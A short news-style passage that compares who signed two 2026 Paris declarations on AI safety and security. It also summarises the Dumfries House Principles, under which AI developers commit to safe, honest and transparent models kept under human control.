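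The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, and invites more to join. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, names nine governments and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and omits Japan's Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the subjects on which the signatories wanted immediate results. The United States is on neither list. Of the six companies that signed at the White House, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris.

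Those two also signed the Dumfries House Principles in December, along with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the ten principles after King Charles invited people to discuss AI at Dumfries House in Scotland. Developers agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. They also endorsed aims such as fairness, human dignity and protecting the environment. The principles are broader than anything in the White House agreement and harder to test, and LaCasse found it unclear whether they bind anyone.
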